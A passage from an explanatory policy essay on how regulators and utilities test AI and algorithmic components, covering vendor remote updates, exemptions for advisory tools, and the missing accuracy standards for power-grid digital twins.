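A firm may run its tests in an environment supplied by the exchange, which knows its own trading system better than any trader. The same arrangement could help in power grids, where different parties own different pieces of equipment. A grid operator could maintain a shared twin and let battery owners, solar farms and distribution companies test their controllers in it. They would still have to give the operator accurate settings for their equipment.

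### Changes that escape the rules

Tools that only advise people often face lighter rules. The trading rules exempt an algorithm from most testing requirements if it only makes investment decisions and people carry out the orders. This exemption is reasonable only if people consider each recommendation, and New Zealand's experience in 2021 suggests that they may not.

The rules are also weak on changes to data. Nobody at Cloudflare would have regarded each new feature file as an update to an algorithm. Requiring full approval for every file would be unworkable, but the rule could cover the process that makes the files. An operator can also reword a language model's instructions without changing the software, so a company's own list of changes that need testing should name instructions, permissions and data files.

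### Who tests a vendor's remote update?

CISA reports that vendors increasingly build AI into their equipment, including models that predict grid frequency, and that some of these devices may need an internet connection to work. A utility could therefore receive a new version of its load-shedding model without requesting it.

Under NERC's standard, if the vendor provides a way to do so, a utility must verify that new software comes from the right source and that nobody has tampered with it. These checks stop an attacker's update, but a genuine update with a badly set threshold would pass both. The AI Act makes the supplier responsible for testing, but a supplier that sells to dozens of utilities can't easily test its product against each one's grid. The Act's 2026 amendments help a little. If a company modifies a system so much that it becomes the new provider, the original supplier must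 generally share known limitations and failure modes and give the new provider access for testing.

The trading rules are the clearest on who is responsible for purchased software. A firm remains fully responsible for the software it buys and for testing it, even if the vendor supplies the test environment. The firm must also have enough knowledge and documentation of the software to meet its obligations. If the same rule applied to power grids, utilities would have a strong reason to refuse equipment that updates itself.

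Until such a rule exists, a utility has to rely on its contracts. CISA recommends that operators demand details of any AI features, the ability to disable them, and notice when a vendor learns that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A utility should also insist that updates wait for its approval and go to its test environment first. Even then, if ten utilities on the same grid approve the same update on the same night, the release has not been staged across the grid. Only the vendor or the grid operator could spread out the dates, and none of these rules requires either to do so.

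### Is there a standard for a twin's accuracy?

None of these rules specifies how accurate a twin must be. CIP-010-5 requires utilities to minimise the differences between test and live environments but sets no numerical limit, and the trading rules set no standard for how closely a simulated market must resemble a real one. The AI Act's thresholds apply to the AI system, not to the simulator used to test it. Aviation regulators have not published accuracy limits for airspace twins either.

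Another North American standard, MOD-033, comes closest to an accuracy rule. It requires regional planners to compare their grid models with the real grid's behaviour at least every two years, including during a disturbance if one has occurred. Each planner writes its own guidelines on what difference is unacceptable. The standard also covers long-term planning models, which may lack the control software and live data that a twin needs for testing an AI component.

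A twin that is accurate on ordinary days can still be badly wrong in an emergency, so a single accuracy figure for all twins would do little good. Regulators could instead require operators to state what each twin is for, publish its errors on recorded disturbances separately from its errors on normal days, and list its known differences from the live system. Utilities already have to keep such a list for some cybersecurity tests, so extending it to cover how the grid behaves would be a fairly small step.
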